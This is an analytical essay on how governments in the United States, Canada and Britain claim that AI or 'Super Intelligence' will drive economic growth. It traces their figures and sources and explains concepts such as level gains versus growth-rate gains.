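# Government claims that superintelligence will drive economic growth: what they assume and how they are contested

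## What a growth claim about superintelligence says, and how to test one

On 17 November 2026 the US president, Donald Trump, told the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in Manila that "Super Intelligence" was the greatest opportunity for economic growth since the Industrial Revolution. The Russian state news agency РИА Новости based the headline of its report, *Трамп назвал искусственный интеллект главной возможностью роста экономики* (2026), on this statement. Trump's statement is a growth claim, meaning an official statement that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will raise national output, productivity or employment. Governments have made many such claims since 2025. Some include a figure, such as a sum added to output or a number of jobs, while others, like Trump's, do not. Economists' estimates range from a small fraction of a percentage point of extra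 growth a year to explosive growth, in which the world economy expands by about 30% a year.

The Manila sentence fits anywhere in that range, and it is hard to think of anything that could happen in the next twenty years that would prove Trump wrong. It is unclear which technology he meant, because since 29 September his government has used Super Intelligence (SI) as its name for everything that US law defines as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The name covers spam filters as well as a machine that outthinks every living scientist. The comparison with the Industrial Revolution includes no growth rate or date. That revolution ran from the second half of the eighteenth century into the first half of the nineteenth, according to РИА Новости, so the sentence is compatible with a boom next year or a slow climb that lasts into the 2100s.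 Trump spoke of the United States and ASEAN working together but did not say how they would divide the proceeds. He also hedged, telling the same audience that "they say" SI will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and then adding "We'll see", according to Magsaysay (2026), in *Trump touts ‘biggest’ US-Philippine trade deal, renews AI push*.

### The case for making such claims

Growth has done more than anything else to reduce poverty. In *Growth Is Good for the Poor* (2002), the World Bank economists David Dollar and Aart Kraay compared 92 countries over four decades and found that the incomes of the poorest fifth rose, on average, at the same rate as everyone else's. In China, the largest case, close to 800 million people left extreme poverty in the forty years after the reforms of 1978, while the economy grew by about 9% a year. So a government that thinks it has found a new source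 of growth has good reason to say so.

Growth is linked to life expectancy too, but more loosely. People in rich countries live longer, and growth pays for clean water and hospitals. But the demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25% of the world's gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He attributed most of the rest to medical and public-health advances that countries could adopt without first becoming richer. Defenders of growth can reply that rich economies paid for the research. AI's advocates could also use Preston's result, though they seldom do, to argue that a cheap drug discovered with AI's help could lengthen lives even in places where it adds little to national income.

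Governments also cannot wait for proof of a growth claim, because power lines and training programmes take years to complete and evidence about a general-purpose technology comes late. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David showed that electricity gave American factories their big rise in productivity only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around small electric motors.

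This is a good argument for preparing, but a much weaker one for sounding certain. Planners need a range of estimates, such as electricity demand if firms adopt AI slowly and if they adopt it fast, because a phrase like "greatest since the Industrial Revolution" is too vague to use in deciding how big a substation should be.

### Superintelligence and artificial general intelligence

The technical term "superintelligence", written as one lower-case word, means AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Today's models don't meet this definition because they beat specialists at some tasks but fail at others.

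Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, which makes it less capable than superintelligence. OpenAI, one of the frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable models), defined AGI more commercially in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

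Bostrom measures a machine against human thought, while OpenAI measures it against paid work, and the difference matters for growth claims. If systems exist that do most paid work better than people and are cheap to run, substantial growth follows almost by definition, so the dispute is over whether both conditions will be met. Bostrom's definition leaves out cost. A superintelligence might outperform every physicist and still barely change national output if only three copies existed and each cost more per hour than a team of scientists.

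### Output, productivity and two kinds of gain

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a year. Counting only final goods avoids counting flour twice, once at the mill and again in the bread. GDP leaves out most things without a price, such as a free answer from a chatbot, and includes spending to repair damage, such as the damage from a cyberattack.

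A country can raise GDP by working more hours or by getting more out of each hour. Output per hour worked is labour productivity. It rises when workers get more equipment, and it rises when the same people with the same equipment produce more. Economists measure that second source as total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labour and capital combined. The standard accounting is:

growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour worked)

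Suppose capital earns a third of national income. If capital per hour grows by 3% in a year and total factor productivity (TFP) by 1%, labour productivity grows by 2%, half of it from extra capital. This split matters for AI because building data centres raises GDP during construction and capital per hour afterwards, even if the models they run turn out to be useless. TFP is the usual measure of what the technology itself adds, but it is rough, because statisticians calculate it by subtraction and every error in the other figures ends up in it.

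The distinction most easily lost in growth claims is between a level gain and a growth-rate gain. A level gain is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth-rate gain is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate.

Suppose a country's economy grows by 2% a year. In one possible future, AI lets offices do their paperwork in fewer hours. The savings spread over ten years, until output is 10% higher than it would have been. The offices then have no more time to save, and growth returns to 2% a year. In another future, AI speeds up research, useful ideas keep arriving faster than before, and the economy grows by 3% a year from then on.

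| Years from now | Output without AI | With a level gain of 10%, spread over ten years | With a growth-rate gain of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 134 | 134 |
| 30 | 181 | 199 | 243 |
| 50 | 269 | 296 | 438 |

Both economies grow by about 3% a year for the first ten years, so three good years of output figures would fit either future. After fifty years, the first country is 10% richer than it would have been without AI, and the second is 63% richer. A permanent 10% gain is still a lot of money, and a government could defend it proudly. But comparisons with the Industrial Revolution imply the kind of growth in the right-hand column, while hours saved on existing tasks, taken alone, support only the 10% gain in the column next to it.

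### How far an official statement binds anyone

Speeches are not binding. The morning after the summit in Manila, Trump said of the Philippines that "We've just consummated a very big trade deal", but the Philippine ambassador to Washington then said that nobody had signed anything, as Magsaysay reported. Speeches still matter as early signs. CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reports that Trump announced the new name for AI on 22 September 2026. A week later, he signed an order requiring federal agencies to use that name.

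A strategy document records what a government intends, and its verbs usually show this. In listing the administration's achievements, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 "called for" the removal of burdensome regulations, then lists orders that the president had "signed". A plan that calls for something needs somebody else to do it, such as an agency that rewrites a rule or a legislature that passes a law, and readers can check whether anyone has.

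Executive orders and budgets direct officials and money. An executive order is a written directive from the president to officials inside the executive branch, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page on one such order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order of 2 June 2026 in the Federal Register, gave the Committee on National Security Systems thirty days to prioritise the cyber defence of the systems in its charge. The order is concrete because it names a body, a task and a deadline. A budget is similarly concrete, because money for one purpose has to come from somewhere.

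Even so, an order can contain sentences that don't require anyone to act. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025), an order on AI for science, describes AI as an important frontier of discovery and economic growth, but it does so in its opening section on purpose, which gives no official a task. Signing the order doesn't give a growth claim force, so the useful check is whether the claim appears in a clause that tells someone to do something.

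Texts that several states agree on are harder to rank by legal force. A treaty binds its parties under international law, whereas a declaration or a set of principles carries only political weight and may bind less than a minor order to a single agency. But because every government involved has had a chance to remove what it disliked, the text shows how much of a leader's speech the others would endorse. In Manila, they endorsed very little. *Trump wants to make a pitch for the US in ASEAN* (See, 2026) reported that the summit with Trump produced ten principles for public-private partnerships against online scams, but no deal on the region's most pressing economic or AI concerns.

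### Six questions

The order of these questions matters because nobody can work out a growth rate for a technology that hasn't been clearly named, or look for evidence for a rate that hasn't been stated.

1. What did the official say, and what does the word mean? A reader who skips this will take a study of office workers with chatbots as proof of what superintelligence would do, or as disproof, and it is neither.

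2. What growth rate does the claim imply? Large sums mislead without a division. A trillion dollars spread over ten years, in an economy that produces thirty trillion a year, comes to a third of one percent of output.

3. What theory and what measurements support that rate? Any forecast rests on assumptions, above all about bottlenecks, the necessary tasks that AI does not speed up and that therefore limit total output. If nobody asks, the assumption passes for a finding.

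4. Who gains? GDP is a total. If output rises by 10% while the labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits) falls from 60% to 54%, workers as a group earn slightly less than before. The growth claim would have come true all the same.

5. What risk does the claim leave out? Trump did tell his audience in Manila to be careful with the technology, РИА Новости reported, but a general call for care puts nothing on the other side of the scales. When a forecast of benefits stands next to a blank, every precaution looks like pure loss.

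6. Who answers for the result? A promise about 2040 will outlast the career of almost any official who makes it. Unless somebody has to report on whether the growth came, and somebody has to pay if the systems do harm, the promise costs its author nothing, and listeners should discount it accordingly.

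## Establish what is meant: United States statements and the "Super Intelligence" order

Until late September 2026, American official documents made the growth claim about "artificial intelligence", and most of them put no number on it. The current series starts with an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which Trump signed three days after returning to office (Federal Register, 2025, published 31 January). Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. This is an aim, which a president can set without showing that it is achievable. Competitiveness also differs from growth, since a country can take customers from its rivals without the world economy growing. The order gave a group of advisers 180 days to write a plan.

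The advisers delivered America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. In its introduction they promised "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance", all at once. Their recommendations were more ordinary. They wanted to exempt data centres from some environmental reviews, upgrade the power grid, have federal agencies invest in AI, set up centres where researchers and start-ups could test AI tools, and limit federal purchases to models free of "top-down ideological bias". Most of these measures would plausibly lead to more building or quicker adoption, but the advisers did not estimate how much output any of them would add.

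The same month, Trump signed an order on selling American AI abroad, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Tech* (2025). It opens by forecasting that AI "will define the future of economic growth" for decades. The forecast includes no growth rate, so it could fit growth of 2% a year or 10%.

In his order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security, published on the White House website, Trump instead makes a claim about the past. He credits his government with "tremendous technological growth and economic investment in AI", which he attributes to the removal of his predecessor's "bureaucratic constraints". This claim is about technology and spending, not GDP. After one paragraph he moves on to cyber defence and a voluntary scheme under which developers can show the government their most capable models before release.

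The claim about causes can be compared with the government's own figures. American investment in information-processing equipment and software grew by 5.5% in 2024 and at an annual rate of 28% in the first half of 2025. The jump came after Trump took office, which supports the claim, but before the Action Plan and before the tax law of 4 July 2025, which let firms deduct the full cost of data-centre equipment at once. Until then he had mainly cancelled the Biden administration's AI policies. The best known required developers of the largest models to report safety tests and told agencies to write guidance. It is hard to see how dropping these requirements could set off a construction boom within months. Some firms may have ordered equipment early because they expected the tax change. But private investors had already put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, so competition between the companies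 is at least as good an explanation.

### The argument for a second Great Divergence

The economic argument comes from the Council of Economic Advisers, a small body of economists inside the president's office. The Council made it in a January 2026 report on AI and a "great divergence" between countries, and again in April in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President.

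1. For centuries most economies grew at a similarly slow rate. Then some countries industrialised and left the others behind. Historians call this the Great Divergence, a name that Kenneth Pomeranz's book of 2000 made common.

2. People often compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. The Council treats the comparison as a condition: if AI turns out to be as transformative, a second divergence could follow.

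3. The spending is already on a historic scale. By the Council's calculation, AI-related investment raised US GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. Railway investment took 0.9% of American GDP in 1839 and 2.6% at its peak in 1854.

4. The United States ranks first on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption, with China second and the European Union third.

5. AI therefore has the potential to raise GDP significantly in "countries that embrace it", and the leaders pull away from the rest.

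The second step does most of the work. Anyone who grants that AI will match the Industrial Revolution has already granted most of the conclusion, and the Council doesn't try to prove it. It says that the future impact is uncertain and that it will concentrate on what economists can measure today. (A page later it writes that generative AI "will initiate a new wave of profound economic transformation", so the caution comes and goes.)

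The railway comparison shows that investors are spending a great deal, but not what they will get in return. The Council warns that some AI investments will lose money, and it admits in a footnote that it could not find the exact railway figure to match the 1.3%. The 1.3% is also a measure of spending on construction and equipment, and does not include any later gain in productivity.

The Council calls total factor productivity (TFP) the key to AI's effect on growth, but explains that TFP responds late to new technology. It says many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. The Council therefore tracks spending, model performance and adoption as early signs. This is a reasonable way to follow a young technology, but all three would also rise in a boom that proved wasteful.

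The fourth step has the best figures behind it, and they don't all point the same way.

| Measure | United States | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109 billion | China: $9 billion |
| Private AI investment, 2013 to 2024 | more than $470 billion | European Union: about $50 billion |
| Large-scale AI systems, total by 2024 | 154 | all other countries: 177 |
| Computing capacity for AI, May 2025 | about 74% | all other countries: about 26% |
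| Visits to ChatGPT | 19% | all other countries: 81% |

The investment gap with China is smaller than it looks, because the first row leaves out government spending. The Council cites an estimate of $56 billion for China's public spending on AI in 2025. The computing figure is also rough, because its data set covers only 10 to 20% of the world's computing capacity.

The last row matters more. America has a huge lead in paying for AI but a much smaller one in using it. Its share of ChatGPT visits is below its roughly one-quarter share of world output, and Israel and Singapore use Anthropic's Claude more per person than any other country. Middle-income economies accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and low-income economies for less than 1%, partly because they lack electricity. If productivity gains go to whoever uses the tools, these figures suggest a gap between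 the poorest countries and everyone else, but they provide little evidence about a gap between America and Europe.

Other adoption figures in the White House chapter cover only the United States. The share of American firms that use AI to produce goods and services rose from under 4% in 2023 to about 10% in September 2025, and about 40% of workers use generative AI at work. That is fast, but the figures can't show whether American adoption is outpacing adoption elsewhere, as a divergence would require.

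Any American lead also depends on how quickly other countries catch up. Britain tried to keep its lead in the Industrial Revolution with laws that barred skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843. A new AI model can reach a phone in Jakarta on the day of its release. The Council also cites a Microsoft report which found that seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that the last of the seven, Israel, was eleven months behind the United States. That is a very short lead compared with Britain's in the steam engine. US restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China may lengthen it. But Trump's export order of July 2025 aims to have American AI "adopted worldwide", and if it succeeds, American firms will make the sales and other countries will gain the productivity from using it.

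Pomeranz is also an odd source to cite for the last step. He argued that the richest parts of China kept level with England until well into the eighteenth century, and he attributed much of England's later lead to conveniently located coal and to land in the Americas. England did not gain either by investing early in a new technology. The nearest modern equivalents would be cheap electricity and access to chips, so an argument based on his book would need to be about those.

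The Council is least convincing when it tries to show that the divergence is already happening. It compares members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, with the Group of Seven rich democracies. Between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, the members' economies grew by an average of 2.5% a year and the Group of Seven's by 1.1%. The Council finds this unsurprising, given the members' "forward-looking view of AI". But the members include Qatar, a gas exporter, and the partnership was formed only in December 2025, after the period measured. It brought together economies that were already growing faster, so the gap does not show that their views on AI raised growth.

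In the chapter, the Council makes its own growth forecasts only for government policies. It expects deregulation across the economy to add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades, and the 2025 tax law to add more than one percentage point a year for four years. For AI, it collects other people's estimates. An AI growth figure introduced with "the White House estimates" may therefore be one of those outside estimates or the Council's own forecast for a policy.

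### What the order of 29 September requires

The White House issued *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), officially Executive Order 14434, a week after Trump tried out the name at the United Nations. In between, he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and the first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc noted that the order cites no other consultation. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump signed the order on the same day as technology executives signed a separate accord with him.

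The order, as quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), gives two sorts of reason for the new name. The first is that the leading models have gone well beyond copying or automating single parts of human thinking and keep improving, so the old name understates what they can do. People can argue about this with evidence. The second reason, that the name should reflect the "limitless opportunities" the technology creates for Americans, is promotional. Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, was open about this purpose in October, when she said that the name reinforces the administration's focus on innovation and on "strengthening our economy" (Silverman, 2026, *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"*). On her account, the name is part of the growth claim, and every agency that uses it repeats some of that claim.

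Agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and anything else that isn't a statute. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old terms, and that the whole instruction applies only to the "maximum extent permitted by law". The order binds officials in the sense that it tells them to do something, but the duties it creates concern wording and definitions, and it doesn't require anyone to make the economy grow.

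The "Super Intelligence" order uses the federal definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, as did Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers. The technology called Super Intelligence in 2026 is therefore legally the same one that was meant to secure American dominance in 2025.

That section, as given in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, describes a "machine-based system" that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under this description, the system perceives its environment, uses automated analysis to turn those perceptions into a model, and uses the model to work out options.

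An ordinary spam filter does all of this, so it counts as Super Intelligence under the order. A person sets the objective of keeping junk out of the inbox. The filter reads incoming mail, which is its environment, and builds a statistical model from messages that users have marked as junk. Suppose half of all mail is junk, and the word "lottery" appears in 5% of junk messages and 0.1% of genuine ones. Out of 10,000 messages, 250 junk messages and 5 genuine ones will contain the word, so the filter predicts that a new message containing it is junk with a probability of about 98%. It then moves the message to another folder, which is a decision that influences a virtual environment. Such filters were in common use by the early 2000s.

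Congress deliberately defined AI broadly in the statute, because it was setting up research programmes and advisory committees and had no reason to exclude simple systems. It defined AI by what a system does and set no minimum for how well the system does it. "Superintelligence" in the technical sense requires an extremely high level of performance, whatever the method. Trump's order applies the name "Super Intelligence" to the statute's broad definition of AI. His stated reasons apply to a handful of frontier models, but his definition also covers all other AI systems.

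The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of SI to Congress and say whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI. No proposal appears to have become public by 6 December, when Giella still gave the old statutory wording as the definition in force. Kratsios may have met the deadline in private, because he has to submit a text but not publish it. Until a proposal becomes public, a federal statement about Super Intelligence can be about any software that makes predictions.

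### How an estimate changes its subject

In April, five months before the renaming, the president's Council of Economic Advisers had distinguished current AI from AGI and superintelligence. It described intelligence by how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does each. It called today's systems, including ChatGPT, "specialized" or "narrow" because people can still do many things that these systems can't. It used "AGI" and "superintelligence" in roughly their technical senses.

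Citing the economist Robin Hanson, the Council wrote that AGI, or AI able to do every human task, would lead to "absolutely explosive growth" and a very different world. It called this an important subject for further study but placed it "generally outside the scope" of the chapter. Every estimate in its table of forecasts except Hanson's assumes that AI replaces human labour only in part.

The highest estimate for ordinary AI is a GDP 45% larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Hanson's figure for machines that do everything is also 45%, but that is growth per year, which would make the economy 41 times its starting size after ten years.

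Under the order of 29 September, an agency can no longer write "AI". If it wanted a press release to cite Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate that AI will raise world GDP by 7% over ten years, it might write that independent economists expect Super Intelligence to raise GDP by 7%. But Goldman Sachs was estimating the effect of tools that take over part of people's work. A reader who knows the technical meaning of "superintelligence" would think that economists had studied machines that surpass the best human minds and found an effect of 7%, which no economist in the Council's table did.

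A speaker can also start with the promise that Super Intelligence will outdo the Industrial Revolution, then cite the table when asked for evidence. The scale of that promise comes from Hanson's scenario, but the evidence comes from chatbots and office software. The Council's chapter marked the shift between the two, so a reader could see it. By using one name for both, a speaker can hide that shift without lying.

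Replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" would make the April chapter nearly unreadable. It would define superintelligence as Super Intelligence that surpasses people and describe today's Super Intelligence as narrow. The Council doesn't have to make these changes, because the order doesn't apply to documents already issued, but the problem will arise in next year's report.

In a milder case, the Department of Energy announced research awards under the Genesis Mission, the government's programme on AI for science, as a way to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Giella found that six of the twelve projects listed from the department's Office of Science have "AI" in their titles. One is about separating substances at interfaces and another about reasoning over what lies underground. These projects may be excellent and may well raise output in their industries, but they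 are specialised tools of the kind the Council had called narrow.

Readers can quickly clarify any growth figure attached to Super Intelligence by finding the study behind it and checking whether that study assumes AI would do some human work or all of it.

### The case for the new name

The name "Super Intelligence" came from an online poll, but its defenders can reasonably argue that "artificial intelligence" was aspirational too. The computer scientist John McCarthy used that term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, when no machine came close to fitting it, and people got used to it. Guy Zidkia, who runs the company mylo AI, told Newsweek that the new term "doesn't create a new technological revolution" and only acknowledges the direction of one already under way.

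AI systems are quickly becoming more capable. The Council reported that frontier systems were already "vastly better than humans at many exams and tasks", and that their score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing software, had risen from 4% to 72% in a year. The length of the software tasks that AI can complete had doubled every seven months for six years, a pace that more than triples it each year. The Council also wrote that the best agents could not yet carry out substantive projects by themselves, but that is out of date. As of December 2026, the strongest models regularly complete programming jobs that would take an expert a full working day or longer. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all say that they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has recently warned that superintelligence is coming soon.

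The Council's own definitions could even support the name. If "superintelligence" describes how well a system performs rather than how many things it can do, a narrow system can be superintelligent at its one task.

That last argument would also apply to a pocket calculator, which is the Council's own example of superhuman performance at a single task. The rest of the case would justify a special name for frontier systems, which Kratsios could still propose. It doesn't justify giving that name to every system that predicts or recommends something, because the trend in frontier models doesn't extend to simpler systems such as spam filters.

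The case also makes the growth claim harder to support. If frontier systems really are moving beyond narrow AI, estimates that assume narrow AI describe them less and less well. But if the systems are ordinary enough for those estimates to apply, the new name exaggerates. Rising capability doesn't provide a growth estimate for the new systems either, because a model can get much better at its tasks while a lack of power lines, permits or customers delays the economic gains.

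### Who uses the word, and who refuses

The day after the UN speech, the defence news site Defense One pointed out that Trump was rebranding AI with a term that already had a technical meaning (Croxton, 2026, *'Super Intelligence'*). Two months later, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that some experts were calling the name more aspirational than accurate.

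The timing made the confusion over the term worse in Congress. On 23 September, the day after Trump announced the name, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that leading progressives wanted to ban superintelligence, by which they meant one type of AI. Six days later the executive branch gave a nearly identical name to all types. Senator Bernie Sanders repeated the call for a ban in early December. Anyone who reads the word in its official sense will think he wants to ban all AI, including spam filters, and opponents of the ban have reason to encourage that misreading.

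Governor Gavin Newsom of California rejected the name within a day, signing an order under which state agencies keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives from California, wrote on 1 December that Congress would not use the term SI from next year. He made an exception for a frontier language model that is close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or has reached it. Although Lieu opposes the order, his exception is roughly the definition that would make the order's use of the term defensible.

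Trump has gone further since signing the order. On 8 October he called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", while the White House was still using the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), which drew on reporting by Axios. On 27 October he promised to ban the term in "all relevant documents, and everything else". He has no evident power over "everything else", and the order he signed applies only to the executive branch.

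Even there, the change is incomplete. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the new name on a web page whose menu still offered "Lead the World in AI" and a link to AI.Gov, the government's AI site. Giella judged in December that officials had mostly complied, but she found both terms on several major agencies' pages. The State Department calls Pax Silica its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, has said it is working on the change.

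Companies have to comply with rules written in both vocabularies. Wiley Rein's lawyers warn that federal language may diverge from international standards, state laws and firms' own compliance programmes. The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey similarly argues in *AI by any other name?* that the legal definitions haven't changed for now, but the people who run governance programmes still have a terminology problem.

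The renaming order may also distort economists' data on AI adoption. The Council's figure for AI use in production, which rose from under 4% of firms to about 10%, comes from a Census Bureau survey of businesses. It is unclear whether the order applies to survey questionnaires. If it does, a bakery that uses machine learning to forecast its flour orders will have to decide whether it uses "Super Intelligence". Many such firms would probably answer no, and recorded adoption would fall even if none had stopped using the software.

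## Compare other governments' claims and trace their figures

Most other governments still say "artificial intelligence" rather than "superintelligence", and several have given a figure for the growth they expect from it. A figure makes a claim easier to check only if readers can find its source, and often they can't.

### Canada's C$200 billion

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, launched a national strategy, "AI for All", in Toronto on 4 June 2026. In the launch announcement, he set targets of C$200 billion in additional growth, 250,000 new AI-related jobs over five years, and a rise in AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034.

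The Government of Canada promises less in the full text of *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). It says it will "support the unlocking of" a 3% increase in GDP, worth nearly C$200 billion, and help create "up to" 250,000 jobs by 2031. Ten pages later it projects "over 250,000" jobs, so the maximum becomes a minimum. The Star's *Canada says AI strategy will help create 250,000 jobs* (2026) left out the earlier hedges and reported that the government expected the strategy to increase GDP by 3%.

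The 3% and the C$200 billion don't obviously match. Canada produces a little over C$3 trillion a year, so 3% of GDP is about C$100 billion, half the claimed sum. *Canada’s new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth* (Hemmadi and Osman, 2026) describes the C$200 billion as a cumulative total by 2031, and adding up several years of gains could explain the difference. But the government doesn't call the sum cumulative, and its list of outcomes gives no date for the GDP gain. The yearly growth rate depends on whether the sum is cumulative.

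The government names no study behind the 3%, and none can be found. It does report a forecast that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3 to 1.1% a year "even before the Strategy's impacts". Over five years that compounds to between 1.5% and 5.6%, a range that includes the headline 3%. The 3% may be what the strategy is meant to add to the gains AI would bring anyway, for a total of up to nearly 9%. Or it may be roughly what Canada would gain without the strategy. The text fits both readings, and they lead to opposite conclusions about whether the strategy is worth its cost.

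The range has no named source either. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a similar range in 2025. They estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the large economies most exposed to it.

One Canadian figure can be traced to a report by Microsoft and the consultancy Accenture. The government writes that "some estimates" have generative AI alone adding C$187 billion a year by 2030, without saying whose they are. Microsoft's *Empowering the Future* gives the same sum and credits the report with Accenture. BNN Bloomberg's *Generative AI could add $187 billion to Canada's economy by 2030* (2024) says as much as C$180 billion was to come from productivity and C$7 billion from new AI products and services.

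Microsoft links the estimate to time savings of up to 125 hours per worker a year, or half an hour each working day. Saved time raises output only if workers do something useful with it, so the estimate assumes that employers find more work for them. Microsoft also sells the kind of software that is supposed to save the time. The estimate may still be right, but a government that quotes it should tell readers who made it.

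The target of 250,000 jobs has no source, and its wording changes. Ministers write of "AI-related" jobs, "AI-relevant" jobs and jobs created "through the adoption of AI". A nurse hired for a ward where software monitors patients' heart rates might count under the last two but not the first. Ministers also don't say whether they have subtracted the jobs that AI will remove. A separate promise of up to 90,000 jobs and work placements for young people includes 45,000 from student placements and summer jobs, and it is unclear whether these count towards the 250,000.

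The adoption target at least has a measured starting point. Statistics Canada found that 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and 14.5% planned to do so within the following year. To reach 60% by 2034, adoption would have to rise by more than five percentage points a year, about twice the planned increase. Other measures give a much higher starting point. Hemmadi and Osman cite a federal development bank report that found 30% of small and medium-sized firms already used generative AI tools. Because that is half the target, a future government could report a large rise in adoption by switching surveys, even if no more firms used AI.

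The support is also small compared with the target. The same bank's C$500 million lending programme is meant to help over 1,000 firms, in a country with more than a million employers. Among firms that don't use AI, 78% told Statistics Canada they couldn't see how it would benefit what they sell. Conservatives and independent experts called the 50-page strategy "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026).

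### Why market size is not growth

Carney's launch announcement also cites a world AI market of US$4.8 trillion by 2033, again without a source. The figure matches one from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* projected, based on forecasts by commercial research firms, that the market would grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033.

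The size of a market is the amount that buyers pay sellers. Suppose an accountancy firm in Halifax cancels a C$50,000 contract for old bookkeeping software and spends the same amount on an AI system. The AI market has grown by C$50,000, but the firm's spending hasn't changed. That market figure is the same whether the new system works no better than the old one, in which case the economy has gained nothing, or lets the staff take on C$300,000 worth of extra clients in the same hours, in which case it has gained a lot.

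Falling prices can move market size and GDP in opposite directions. If the price of AI halves and firms use 50% more of it, the market shrinks by a quarter. Unlike GDP, market totals can also count the same chip three times, in the sales of the chip maker, the data centre and the model developer.

When a Canadian customer buys a subscription from an American company, the purchase is an import, which adds to the world market but not to Canadian output. The government complains in its strategy that small firms that rely on foreign cloud services are "sending Canadian dollars offshore". The market projection is relevant to Canadian exporters such as Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models to businesses. But ministers haven't estimated Canada's share of the sales, which they would need to do to turn the projection into a growth claim.

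### Britain's £47 billion

The British figure is better sourced. In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, fifty recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. When they announced it, ministers cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if Britain fully embraced it. Ministers put the gains at an average of up to £47 billion a year over a decade.

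The phrases "as much as" and "if fully embraced" show that the 1.5 points are the top of a range. IMF economists modelled AI's effects in 2024, using Britain as one of their examples. In their model, the gain depends on how far AI helps skilled workers instead of replacing them, and on how much it raises productivity across the economy. The economists have to assume both, so the result is conditional, and it is fair to quote it that way.

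The British government seems to have taken the IMF's most hopeful growth rate and then understated what it would be worth. If productivity growth rose by 1.5 percentage points and stayed there, the gains would compound until output was about 16% higher after ten years, which is hundreds of billions of pounds a year. Ministers presented £47 billion as the average annual gain, but that is only about 1.5% of a £3.1 trillion economy, so it looks like the gain from one year of faster growth.

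Ministers got the jobs figure at the launch by adding up pledges from three companies, which came to 13,250 jobs and £14 billion of investment.

By October 2026 the government was talking more about security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, quotes the Chancellor, John Healey, on spreading "the benefits of AI-enabled growth" across the country. His package includes £165 million for defence against biological threats, £120 million for the AI Security Institute (which tests advanced models), £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in computer systems, and £60 million for other cyber defences. By comparison, a fund that invests in British AI companies gets an extra £60 million.

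The Treasury argues that the economic opportunities "will only be realised" if infrastructure and businesses can withstand attacks. It is plausible that growth depends on security, but that doesn't establish how much growth would follow if security were achieved. The package also includes £10 million a year for research into how AI will reshape jobs. Funding this research is sensible, and by doing so the government acknowledges that it doesn't yet know what the effects will be.

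### A British minister and superintelligence

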